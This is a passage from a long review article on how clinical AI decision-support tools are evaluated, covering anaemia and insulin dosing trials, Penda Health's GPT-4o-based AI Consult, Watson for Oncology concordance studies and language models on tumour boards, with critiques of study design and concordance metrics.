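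The comparison between the two years avoids that problem because it includes every patient, whatever the doctor did. But other changes in the second year could also have raised the figures. A Taiwanese group adds another objection in *Physician Compliance With a Computerized Clinical Decision Support System for Anemia Management* (2023). Barbieri and colleagues had about 9,500 measurements, but many came from the same patients, and patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. Ignoring this makes the result look more certain than it is.

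Later research on ACM examined outcomes other than haemoglobin. In *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk*, Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues (2024) analysed records from Fresenius clinics in ten European countries between 2014 and 2019. They selected patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of ACM's suggestions over six months and matched each with a similar patient at a clinic without the software, which gave about 1,950 pairs. In the following year, the ACM patients had 74.3 hospital admissions per 100 patient-years, compared with 86.7 for the others. Deaths did not differ significantly.

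The matched groups were still quite different. About 75% of the ACM patients received haemodiafiltration, a different form of dialysis, compared with 19.5% of the others. Some earlier studies linked haemodiafiltration to fewer admissions, although three more recent ones found no significant reduction. The clinics with the software were largely those that offered this treatment, so the analysts could not separate the effects of the two. The ACM patients also received more effective dialysis on the usual measure. After the analysts adjusted for that measure, their admissions were still 12% lower.

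Selecting patients by how often their doctors accepted the advice is also a problem, because it excludes patients whose doctors mostly disagreed with the software. Garbelli and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating from the records how likely each patient's doctor was to accept the advice. It would have been simpler to compare all patients at clinics with ACM, including those whose doctors rejected its advice, with all patients at clinics without it. Every author works for Fresenius, which makes the software.

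The Taiwanese group found that doctors can follow software more closely while patients' results get worse. In 2019 their hospital introduced a dosing tool. It applied rules written by kidney specialists and was not AI, but doctors used it in much the same way. The researchers compared records from 2016–2018 with records from 2020, for 717 patients in all. They also ran the rules on the earlier records to see how often doctors' prescriptions already roughly matched what the tool would have suggested. Agreement rose from 56.2% to 78.6%, but the share of haemoglobin measurements on target fell from 61.3% to 56.2%. Fewer measurements were too low (14.8%, down from 17.2%), but more were too high (29.0%, up from 21.5%).

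The researchers conclude that hospitals should work on doctors' compliance with such tools. But their figures fit at least as well with the possibility that doctors followed the tool more often and it led them to overshoot. A before-and-after comparison can't show which explanation is right.

Randomised trials of anaemia software are small. The same Taiwanese article describes a 60-patient trial by Brier and colleagues, in which the software reduced swings in haemoglobin but did not bring more measurements within target, and patients received more ESA. In *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, a pilot trial at five clinics, software based on a mathematical model of red cell production brought more measurements within target than standard care did. That trial enrolled patients whose haemoglobin had been fluctuating, so they had more room to improve. Neither trial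 tested ACM.

### Randomised trials of insulin dosing

Nimri and colleagues (2020) ran an early randomised trial in people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. For six months, either software or physicians guided changes to each participant's insulin doses. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports 108 participants, half in each group, while *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports 122. Both reviews report that the software was non-inferior to physicians at keeping glucose in the target range, meaning any disadvantage was smaller than a preset limit. The software group had fewer severe adverse events. The developers did not fully disclose how the algorithm worked.

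Two newer trials appeared in 2025. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested software on hospital wards in Shanghai, and *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* tested weekly dose recommendations sent through a phone app to adults with type 1 diabetes. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and included seven, the latest from 2025. Three of the seven tested pumps that adjust insulin automatically, without giving anyone a suggestion to review. The other four appear below, along with the trial by Nimri and colleagues and the phone-app trial, neither of which the review included.

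| Trial | Participants and length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimri and colleagues | 108 or 122 people aged 10–21 with type 1 diabetes; 6 months | Dose changes by physicians | Time in target range non-inferior |
| Unsworth and colleagues | 33 adults with type 1 diabetes; 12 weeks on each tool | Calculator that does not adapt to the user | No significant difference in daytime time in range |
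| Avari and colleagues | Adults with type 1 diabetes; 12 weeks on each tool | Standard calculator | 62.5% of time in range against 58.4%, not significant |
| Nayak and colleagues | Adults with type 2 diabetes; 8 weeks | Usual care by clinicians | 81.3% reached good glucose control against 25.0% |
| Ying and colleagues | 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes; 5 days | Dose changes by senior physicians | 76.4% of time in range against 73.6%, non-inferior |
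| *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* | 84 adults with type 1 diabetes; 12 weeks | Calculator that does not adapt to the user | HbA1c fell by 0.40 percentage points more |

Ying and colleagues set the strictest comparison, because each physician in the control group had more than ten years' experience in endocrinology. The software would count as non-inferior if its patients spent up to 6 percentage points less time in the target glucose range, or about an hour and a half less per day. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the software's favour, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. Continuous sensors measured glucose for the trial's main result, but patients could not see those readings and physicians did not use them to make treatment decisions. The main weakness is that the trial covered only five days on a specialist ward, which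 provides little evidence about months of treatment at home.

The largest effect came from the trial by Nayak and colleagues, in which patients reported their morning glucose to a voice assistant at home and received a new dose. The assistant applied standard dosing rules that clinicians had approved, rather than learning from data how to set doses. Patients using it averaged 7.3 dose changes in eight weeks, compared with 1.6 for those in usual care. The result is good evidence that frequent adjustment helps, but it doesn't show that AI chooses better doses than a doctor would. The trial was also small and relied on self-reported glucose readings.

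Unsworth and colleagues tested a tool that learned from each user's past meals and found no benefit. Participants accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% of those from the ordinary calculator. The overall comparison cannot show whether participants were right to reject some of the tool's doses or lost a benefit by doing so.

HbA1c did improve in the phone-app trial, falling from 8.6% to 8.1% with the app and to 8.5% with the calculator. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.75 points, so the benefit could be negligible or substantial. Participants also knew which tool they had, which may have affected how carefully they managed their diabetes. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude from their seven trials that AI has matched existing care but has not consistently beaten it.

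### Penda Health: better care on paper, no clear difference for patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see patients with all kinds of acute and chronic illness. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green mark means the model found no concerns, yellow means it has advice the clinician may open, and red means it has advice the clinician must read before continuing the visit.

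*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then rated visit records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

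Errors were more common than these percentages suggest. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. If that was a 13% reduction, physicians must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. Yet only about one patient in 25 reported not feeling better, so most of the errors must have been harmless, at least in the short term, or harmful in ways patients could not notice.

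A later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics included more than 9,600 patients. Independent physicians again preferred the AI group's work. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that six Kenyan family physicians judged the group's diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. The researchers again found no significant difference in how patients fared. According to ICT&health's *Generatieve AI verbetert besluitvorming in huisartsenzorg*, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Hospital admissions, deaths and patient satisfaction were similar. Spending on antibiotics was lower in the AI group, although clinicians in both groups prescribed them about equally often.

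The two reports give opposite directions for the main result. WEMU describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not significant, whereas the percentages in ICT&health show slightly more failures with AI. Statistically adjusting for differences between the groups could reverse the direction. The trial does not establish whether AI Consult made treatment failure slightly more or less likely.

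The trial's size is part of the explanation. By the formula used above for tumour boards, 9,600 patients are enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to about 1.3%, but not a smaller one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, which by the same formula is enough to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own or need little treatment.

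The physicians' ratings are limited because they were based on the notes, without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes. Clinicians in both groups might have examined a child's chest, but only those in the AI group recorded it, and a rater would see the missing entry as worse care. The measured benefit also depends on the rater. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. GPT-4.1 may favour the kind of notes that AI Consult encourages, because both use OpenAI models.

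Together, the Penda studies provide good evidence that other doctors preferred the records of clinicians with the tool, but not yet that patients were healthier for it. For a patient with diabetes or high blood pressure, a call or check within two weeks would miss most of the benefit or harm anyway.

### What slow disease does to a comparison

Complications may take years to appear, so researchers usually measure an intermediate marker, such as HbA1c or haemoglobin. But a treatment can improve the marker and still do harm in some other way, so Shao and colleagues are too optimistic in expecting the diabetes markers to also show an AI system's effect on long-term complications. Garbelli and colleagues cite an analysis in which higher ESA doses were associated with more strokes, blood clots and deaths, whatever haemoglobin level the patients reached. Two clinics with identical haemoglobin results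 might therefore expose their patients to different risks, so the lower drug dose that Barbieri and colleagues reported is more informative than the haemoglobin result alone.

Even a measure closer to what patients care about may be inconclusive. Hospital admissions were lower among the ACM patients, but deaths were not clearly lower. Garbelli and colleagues suggest that a year may have been too short to detect an effect on survival, or that anaemia control may not have improved enough to produce one.

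An HbA1c result is hardest to tie to a single suggestion when the suggestions are for meal doses. In the trial by Avari and colleagues, participants used the dose calculator about four times a day, or more than 300 suggestions over 12 weeks. Reviewers can learn more about a meal dose from the glucose reading a few hours later. They have no similarly quick check for the anaemia drugs, because red blood cells live for months and each haemoglobin value reflects several monthly doses.

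Patients do not always take what a doctor prescribes. In Nayak and colleagues' study, insulin adherence was 50.2% among patients in usual care and 82.9% among those with the voice assistant. If a dose would lower HbA1c by 0.8 points in people who take it, but only half of patients take it, the average fall is 0.4 points, and a sound suggestion looks half as effective as it was. Without pharmacy or injection records, reviewers may blame the software for poor results caused by missed doses.

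A trial can avoid the adherence problem by keeping patients in hospital, but it then leaves out much of what makes chronic care difficult. Ying and colleagues gave their patients standard meals at regular times and excluded anyone with severe kidney disease. The woman in the earlier insulin example got into trouble after she missed dinners and her kidney function declined, and five days on the ward would have been unlikely to test the software against either problem.

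The software may have changed by the time the results arrive. Ying and colleagues recruited their patients in 2021 and 2022 and published in 2025. Avari and colleagues had to end their trial early because the manufacturer discontinued a device it depended on. Penda's first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. The second version, from January 2025, ran automatically, and Penda kept adjusting it during the first weeks of the study. Its designers also made it possible to replace GPT-4o with another model. An outcome comparison that pooled all these versions would not show how any one of them performed.

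A system's apparent accuracy can also change for reasons outside the software, such as a different mix of patients or staff who have adapted to the tool, according to Poursoltan and colleagues. At Penda, the share of AI-group visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues think clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered these warnings. A reviewer who saw only the number of warnings could just as easily conclude that the software had become less sensitive. To tell these explanations apart, a clinic has to record the software version and alert settings with each suggestion.

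### Evidence about the AI and evidence about its users

Poursoltan and colleagues argue that once clinicians act on a system's output, the system becomes part of an intervention, and researchers should ask whether the whole workflow improves outcomes. Most of the randomised results above are for whole workflows. The Penda results, for instance, reflect the combined effect of the model, the traffic-light display, the clinicians and the managers who encouraged them to use the tool. Another clinic could install the same model without the coaching and get a different result.

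The Shanghai trial comes closer to testing the software's own doses, because physicians adopted 752 of its 760 recommendations. But they reviewed every recommendation, and the eight they did not adopt may have included the most dangerous. The trial therefore supports using the software with a physician's check but does not show that the check is unnecessary.

Agreement between clinicians and software can be evidence about the software alone if the clinicians haven't seen its advice. The Taiwanese group ran its rules on records from before the tool existed and found that doctors' decisions matched its advice 56.2% of the time. Agreement was 78.6% after the tool was introduced, so the tool's influence may not explain most of it. Few hospitals calculate this baseline, although they need only the software and their old records to do it.

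Comparing two programs on the same data fully isolates differences in the software but does not show whether patients benefit. In a trial that Rodrigues and colleagues describe, Kovatchev and colleagues ran a neural network alongside the insulin-pump algorithm it was built to imitate. Given identical inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour. This shows that the network imitated the algorithm closely, but not whether the algorithm dosed well.

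The ACM studies compared patients whose doctors accepted the software's advice with other patients. Such comparisons give the weakest evidence on either question, because the result depends on both the quality of the software's dose and the doctor's skill in recognising when to use it.

### Whether clinics use such results in regular review

Korom and colleagues describe the closest thing to a retrospective review, an audit by Penda's staff of 100 randomly selected cases from the first version of AI Consult. For each case, the quality team read the notes from before the clinician used the tool, the AI's response, and the final notes. They scored the response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Of the 99 cases with enough documentation, 85 scored 4 or 5 and none scored below 3. Because the team chose cases at random instead of waiting for complaints, it could have found bad advice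 that had caused no visible harm.

Reviewers in the audit saw many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice, and clinicians were using the tool in only about 60% of visits. In response, Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically and required clinicians to read its red warnings. The audit files did not include patient outcomes, so reviewers could assess the advice and the clinicians' responses but could not compare them with what happened to the patients.

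Outcomes were considered when something went wrong. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* reports that clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of critical warnings in the 2025 study, and that managers tracked the ignored warnings and coached staff. It also reports that two patients died during the study, and that following the AI's alerts might have prevented both deaths. Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. These findings are compatible, because a warning that a clinician ignores cannot cause harm but may be a missed chance to prevent it. Judging whether the two patients would have lived still requires estimating what would have happened if clinicians had followed the alerts, and the people making that judgement knew that the patients had died.

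Fresenius clinics, by contrast, have been required by a quality programme since 2014 to test haemoglobin every month and bring a set share of patients into the target range. Clinics are accountable for their overall results, not for whether particular suggestions were sound. Those with ACM also have a record of which doses their doctors accepted and rejected. Garbelli and colleagues combined these records with data on patients' later hospital admissions, but for a research paper that appeared about five years after the treatment.

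## Comparisons with the decisions of multidisciplinary boards

Tumour boards may wait years for survival results, so researchers who test AI on board cases usually measure its agreement with the board's decisions instead.

### How a concordance study works

Researchers collect cases that a board has already decided. Someone enters each patient's details into the software, which produces one or more treatment suggestions, and the researchers count how often these match the recorded decision. In some studies the board then looks again at the cases that did not match. The software cannot have influenced the treatment, because the board chose it before anyone entered the case.

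Measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. Suppose a board recommends surgery, radiotherapy and hormone treatment for a woman with breast cancer, and the software suggests surgery, radiotherapy, chemotherapy and another scan. If only identical lists count as a match, this is a disagreement. But the software suggested two of the board's three items (a recall of 67%), two of its four suggestions were also the board's (a precision of 50%), and two of the five different items appeared on both lists (a Jaccard coefficient of 40%). *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), a test of AI for breast cancer meetings, defines all three measures.

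Counting partial matches as agreement can change a result greatly. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, reports that one version of a program called Lung Cancer Assistant matched the recorded treatment exactly in 27% of cases, and in 76% when partial matches counted.

### Watson for Oncology in Bengaluru

IBM's Watson for Oncology, developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, was the first such system to reach hospitals in many countries. For each patient, it sorted treatments into green ("recommended"), amber ("for consideration") and red ("not recommended"). IBM said it covered 13 cancers by 2018 (Advisory Board, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, 2018).

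The best-known test took place at the Manipal cancer centre in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's 2016 recommendations with the treatments the centre's board had chosen for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016. A case counted as concordant if Watson rated the board's treatment green or amber. Where the two disagreed, the board reviewed the case again in 2016, blinded, to allow for treatments and guidelines that had not existed when it first decided. The published concordance was 93%. Several authors worked for IBM.

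Concordance had been 73% before the second review. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, points out that the board reconsidered only the disagreements, so concordance could not fall. The board might also have changed its mind about some of the cases where it had first agreed with Watson, but nobody checked those.

The percentages imply that about 466 cases matched at first and 172 did not, and that about 127 of the 172 matched after the second review. If the board had also reconsidered the 466 and changed its decision to one that differed from Watson's in 10% of them, the final concordance would have been 86%. If it had done so in 27%, concordance would have stayed at 73%.

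The rise has at least two possible explanations. Treatment may have improved between 2014 and 2016, in which case the first comparison was unfair because it set Watson's 2016 software against the board's 2014 decisions. Or the board may have been inconsistent, as any group can be when it decides a difficult case twice. One way to tell would be to check whether the board changed its mind more often about the oldest cases, as it should have if new treatments were the reason. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements would also have shown how often the board reversed itself when Watson had agreed with its original decision.

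Even the 73% figure includes matches with amber treatments. The board's choice was on Watson's green list in 46% of cases. Coiera objects that the study did not report how many amber treatments Watson listed, and a long enough list will almost always contain the board's choice. He also notes that two senior trainees read the records and entered the data by hand, and that nobody tested whether they would have coded the same patient the same way. Their judgement may explain some of the matches.

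Concordance also varied with the patient's cancer and age. The Hospitalist, reporting on an earlier presentation of the study, put concordance in the first comparison at 79% for the 514 cancers that had not spread and 46% for the 124 that had. Somashekhar suggested that concordance varied between tumour types partly because some have fewer available treatments, which makes agreement easier. Concordance was also lower in most older age groups than in patients under 45. Coiera thinks the board may have held back from aggressive treatment in older patients with other illnesses, or considered preferences that Watson's rules did not cover.

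### Stomach cancer and survival in Qingdao

*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also compared concordance with survival, in 235 patients with stomach cancer whom a board at a hospital in Qingdao, China, had assessed between 2016 and 2018. Two senior physicians entered the cases into Watson without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Watson rated the board's treatment green or amber in 54.5% of cases. The study excluded another 63 patients because Watson did not cover their disease. Counting them as mismatches would lower the figure to 43%.

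Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment for cancer stage and two tumour features, the hazard ratio was 0.374, so at any given time the matched patients died at a little over a third of the rate of the others. (The abstract gives 0.312 as the adjusted figure, but the article's table shows that this is the unadjusted one.) Tian and colleagues took the survival result as support for the safety and effectiveness of using AI.

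The result cannot show that using Watson helped anyone, because the doctors ran the cases through Watson after the board had decided. The details of the disagreements also make it unlikely that Watson's preferred treatments were better. Of the 107 patients whose treatment did not match, 55 received SOX, a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson did not offer. Tian and colleagues describe SOX as about as safe and effective as a similar combination on Watson's list. If they are right, receiving SOX instead cannot explain why those patients died sooner. Had Watson offered SOX, concordance would have been 77.9%.

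Confounding by indication is a better explanation. Of the patients whose treatment did not match, 92% had stage III or IV cancer, compared with 79% of the others. The analysis adjusted for stage, but not for whether surgeons could remove the tumour. At least 91 of the 128 patients whose treatment matched had an operation, and patients fit for surgery tend to live longer. Among patients with stage IV disease, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

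### The reports of unsafe advice

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about Watson for Oncology. KFF Health News' summary of the report, *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, says that company specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while IBM was promoting the product around the world. According to the documents, the problem was how Watson had been trained. Engineers and the New York hospital had used a few hypothetical patients and the recommendations of a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. IBM said the recommendations were based on data from real patients, a claim Advisory Board repeats. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much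 of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

The reports of unsafe advice don't contradict the 93% concordance from Bengaluru, published a few months earlier. That study counted a case as concordant if the board's treatment appeared anywhere on the green or amber list, so the same list could also have contained a dangerous treatment without lowering the score. Concordance also gives every mismatch the same weight, whether the software chose a slightly different drug or one that could kill the patient.

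Watson's training also affects what its agreement with a board means. If Watson reproduced the preferences of a few New York specialists, high concordance in Bengaluru showed mainly that the Indian board treated breast cancer as those specialists did. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites studies that found concordance for breast cancer of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand. In the Chinese work, cost was the main reason for disagreement.

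### A panel that judged both sides

Most of these studies use the board's decision as the standard, so they count every disagreement against the AI and cannot show when the board was wrong. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, for example, used this standard for 300 patients.

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, paired Watson's green recommendations with the treatments that clinicians at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok had chosen without seeing Watson's advice. They used only treatments available in Thailand, which removed one common reason for disagreement. Of 313 pairs, 166 were identical. For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's senior oncologists judged both treatments without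 knowing which had come from Watson.

The panel found Watson's treatment unacceptable in 75 of the 147 pairs and the clinicians' in 47. It rejected both in 28 pairs. A study that used the clinicians' choices as the standard would have counted all 47 of their unacceptable decisions as correct. In 19 of those pairs, it would also have counted Watson's acceptable treatment as wrong. Where the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the clinicians' 14 times.

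The panel's notes on individual cases are more useful than the totals. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, the panel rejected Watson's chemotherapy as too toxic at that age. For another lung cancer patient, it preferred Watson's drug because the drug was more affordable. For a patient with rectal cancer, it rejected both treatments as out of date. The last case shows that software and clinicians can make the same kind of mistake. If both had chosen the same outdated treatment, the study would have recorded the pair as identical and the panel would never have seen it.

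This was a fairer test than the one in Bengaluru, but the panel judged by the hospital's own practice. Its members might also have recognised a colleague's habits despite the masking. The study compared Watson with treating clinicians, not with a formal board, and it did not measure patients' health afterwards.

### Language models on tumour boards

Since 2023 researchers have run many similar tests on large language models, which can read a written case summary without anyone coding it by hand, but the central problem with concordance remains. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers, models matched the board in roughly 60% to 70% of 107 decisions. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of them, so if naming the same type of treatment as the board counts as a match, a program that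 answered "chemotherapy" for every patient would have scored 72%.

The models also differ in how readily they recommend a treatment. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* compared two models, and the one with lower concordance was also more cautious. Recommending another scan instead of a treatment lowers a model's concordance even when the scan is a good idea. Specialists also disagree about when they know enough to decide. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), one oncologist agreed with all the reference labels for 50 cases from molecular tumour boards, which choose treatments based on a tumour's genetic changes, while a second agreed with only 34. The second oncologist accepted 19 of the 20 "unsupported" labels but only 1 of the 10 "insufficient information" labels. The two specialists differed on about a third of cases, so a model that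 differs from a board that often is not necessarily worse than a colleague would be.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* dealt with this by running each of 30 cases through GPT-5.4 Thinking three times, on different days, and taking the majority answer. The researchers wanted to imitate how a tumour board reaches a decision. But three runs of one model are not like three specialists with different training, and a doctor who asks once may get the minority answer. It would be fair to ask the board to decide each case three times, since the Bengaluru results suggest that its answers might change too.

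Some newer systems divide a case among several AI agents, each playing a specialist such as a radiologist or an oncologist. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether this improves cancer treatment recommendations. In *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (2025), three senior oncologists, scoring reports blind, rated such a system above a baseline model. Their ratings show which AI reports they preferred, but not whether either system gave better advice than a real board. *TumorBoard* (2026), which describes a system for brain tumours, warns that several agents may restate the same belief and amplify an early error without adding independent evidence. Doctors may therefore mistake agreement among the agents for separate checks by several experts.

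All these comparisons used old or simulated cases, or rated AI reports against one another. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested AI at a working board in Mainz, Germany. Two small language models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, processed 17 patients' cases on an ordinary notebook computer so that no data left the hospital. The board discussed each patient as usual and reached a decision before seeing the models' advice. The ethics committee allowed the board to change its decision only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

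The board changed one of the 17 recommendations (6%, 95% interval 0% to 29%) after gemma-3-12b's advice mentioned an incidental scan finding that nobody had followed up. With an interval this wide, the study can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. In 27% of their ratings of gemma-3-12b and 17% of those of gpt-oss-20b, board members said the advice contained something that could endanger the patient. The models sometimes overlooked earlier radiotherapy, and in one case a model mistook a diagnostic removal of the tonsils for an operation meant to cure the cancer. Larger models might make fewer of these mistakes.

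The models' first choice exactly matched the board's first-line treatment in 35% and 41% of cases, which looks poor. The one clear benefit was the comment about the scan, which was useful because the board had not thought of it. A concordance study measures agreement with the board, so it would barely have reflected this benefit.

| Study | Cases | Who knew which advice came from the AI | Patient outcomes |
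|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues | 638 breast cancers | The board's second review was blinded | Not measured |
| Tian and colleagues | 235 patients with stomach cancer | The physicians entering cases did not know the treatment given | Survival, but Watson had not influenced treatment |
| Suwanvecho and colleagues | 313 pairs of treatments for four cancers | The panel did not know | Not measured |
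| Buhr and colleagues | 17 patients with head and neck cancer | The board knew | Not measured |

These studies all come from cancer care. The figures may not apply to heart teams and lung-disease meetings, because those groups choose among different treatments and see results at different speeds.

### What disagreement can tell a board

If agreement with an AI proves so little, disagreement may be more useful. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues that clinicians should not treat every disagreement as a problem to be settled by deciding who has more authority. It imagines a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. Medical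 guidelines do not settle the question.

Some philosophers think Dr Parker should defer to the AI. Pozzi and colleagues quote Grote and Berens, who find deference reasonable because such an algorithm has probably learned from several experts. However, a system may have learned from only a few, as the history of Watson shows. Pozzi and colleagues reply that the doctor and the software have different information. The AI compares the patient with many similar patients, while Dr Parker has heard that this patient had a bad experience with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding again.

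Laws and guidelines, by contrast, tend to give clinicians the power to overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues argue that these rules don't explain when a clinician should use that power, and that a clinician who simply dismisses the advice loses whatever was useful in it. Kempt and Nagel propose calling a second physician whenever the AI contradicts the first. Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a clot may not have time to wait, and that the second physician might favour yet another treatment. The objection about time is much weaker for a tumour board, which already has several specialists present and rarely has to decide within the hour.

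Pozzi and colleagues argue that Dr Parker should treat the disagreement as a reason to reconsider. She might, for example, decide on a short course of blood thinners. They also stress that the doctor and the AI could both be wrong, and they criticise the common assumption that cases where the two agree need no attention.

They make a good case for taking a second look, but their example is invented and cannot show that second looks improve care. A compromise is also not always safer. If the clot needed no treatment, a short course exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding for no benefit. A board that disagrees with its software in a third of cases also does not have time to reopen them all at length. *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, a shorter piece by Pozzi and Jongsma, does not settle which disagreements need resolving or whether doctors should tell the patient about them.

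How much a board can learn from disagreements with an AI depends on whether the AI makes the same mistakes as the board. Suppose a board chooses between two treatments in 1,000 cases and is right in 800 of them. Two AI systems are each right in 750. One makes its mistakes independently of the board, while the other tends to repeat the board's mistakes.

| Result in 1,000 cases | AI with independent errors | AI that shares the board's errors |
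|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 700 |
| Board right, AI wrong | 200 | 100 |
| Board wrong, AI right | 150 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 150 |
| Concordance | 65% | 85% |

The AI that shares the board's errors has the higher concordance, but it is no more accurate and is much less useful as a check. If the board correctly resolved all 350 of its disagreements with the independent AI, it would find 150 of its 200 errors. Correctly resolving its disagreements with the other AI would reveal only 50, because the AI and the board would agree on the remaining 150.

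Developers can create the second kind of AI unintentionally. Buhr and colleagues cite work in which further training and similar methods raised a small model's agreement with board recommendations to as high as 79%. A model trained on a board's past decisions may learn the board's mistakes as well as its good judgement. A hospital that chooses software by how often it agrees with the board will tend to buy the system that most closely repeats the board's habits.

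### What a board would have to record

A board can learn from disagreement with an AI only if it writes down its own decision before it sees the AI's, as the board in Mainz did. Otherwise, readers of the minutes cannot tell whether the members agreed with the software or gave way to it. The software's influence may be large. In the systematic review of decision-support systems, breast cancer meetings matched a program called OncoDoc2 in 72.9% of cases without its help and in 93.4% with it.

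The board also needs to keep the AI's full answer, including any alternatives it listed, with the date, the software version and the information the AI received. The date matters because, as *TumorBoard* points out, advice that is correct for a newly diagnosed tumour can be wrong after the disease progresses. A reviewer reading the advice a year later needs to know which scan the AI was given.

The reasons for disagreement also matter, and Tian and colleagues worked them out afterwards. In 63 cases, the disagreement reflected gaps in Watson's list of treatments, as 55 patients received SOX and 8 received other treatments that it did not offer. Another 11 patients had chemotherapy without the radiotherapy that Watson recommended. The researchers say that Chinese patients are less willing to accept radiotherapy, partly because of its cost and side effects, and that equipment is limited. A further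 11 patients, all with stage IV cancer, had surgery after drug treatment, where Watson recommended continuing without an operation. These last disagreements were about which treatment works better, and later results could help to show which choice was right.

The record should also include results at dates the board fixes in advance and the treatment the patient finally received, since patients can decline what a board recommends. Recurrence at two years is more informative if everyone agreed beforehand to check it then than if someone looks it up after hearing bad news. The board should also send for review a random sample of cases in which it agreed with the AI, because both may have made the same error. Reviewers could judge treatments without knowing their source, as the Bangkok panel did, though a later section examines how well such masking works.

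A single board will still have too few cases to compare how long patients survived when it followed the advice and when it rejected it. But it can test its reasons for rejecting advice much sooner. If a board keeps rejecting a chemotherapy drug for patients over 75 because it expects kidney damage, it can look at the kidney tests of similar patients who received the drug, at the same hospital or elsewhere, and see within months whether the damage is as common as the members assumed.

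## Surveys and field reports of how hospitals review AI in use

To compare AI advice with patients' outcomes, a hospital has to keep records of the advice, the clinician's response and the outcome, and assign someone to review them. Surveys of US hospitals mostly cover "monitoring", which is broader than retrospective review. A hospital can say that it monitors its AI whether its doctors reread patients' files or it checks once a month that the software still receives normal data.

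### How many hospitals check their AI after launch

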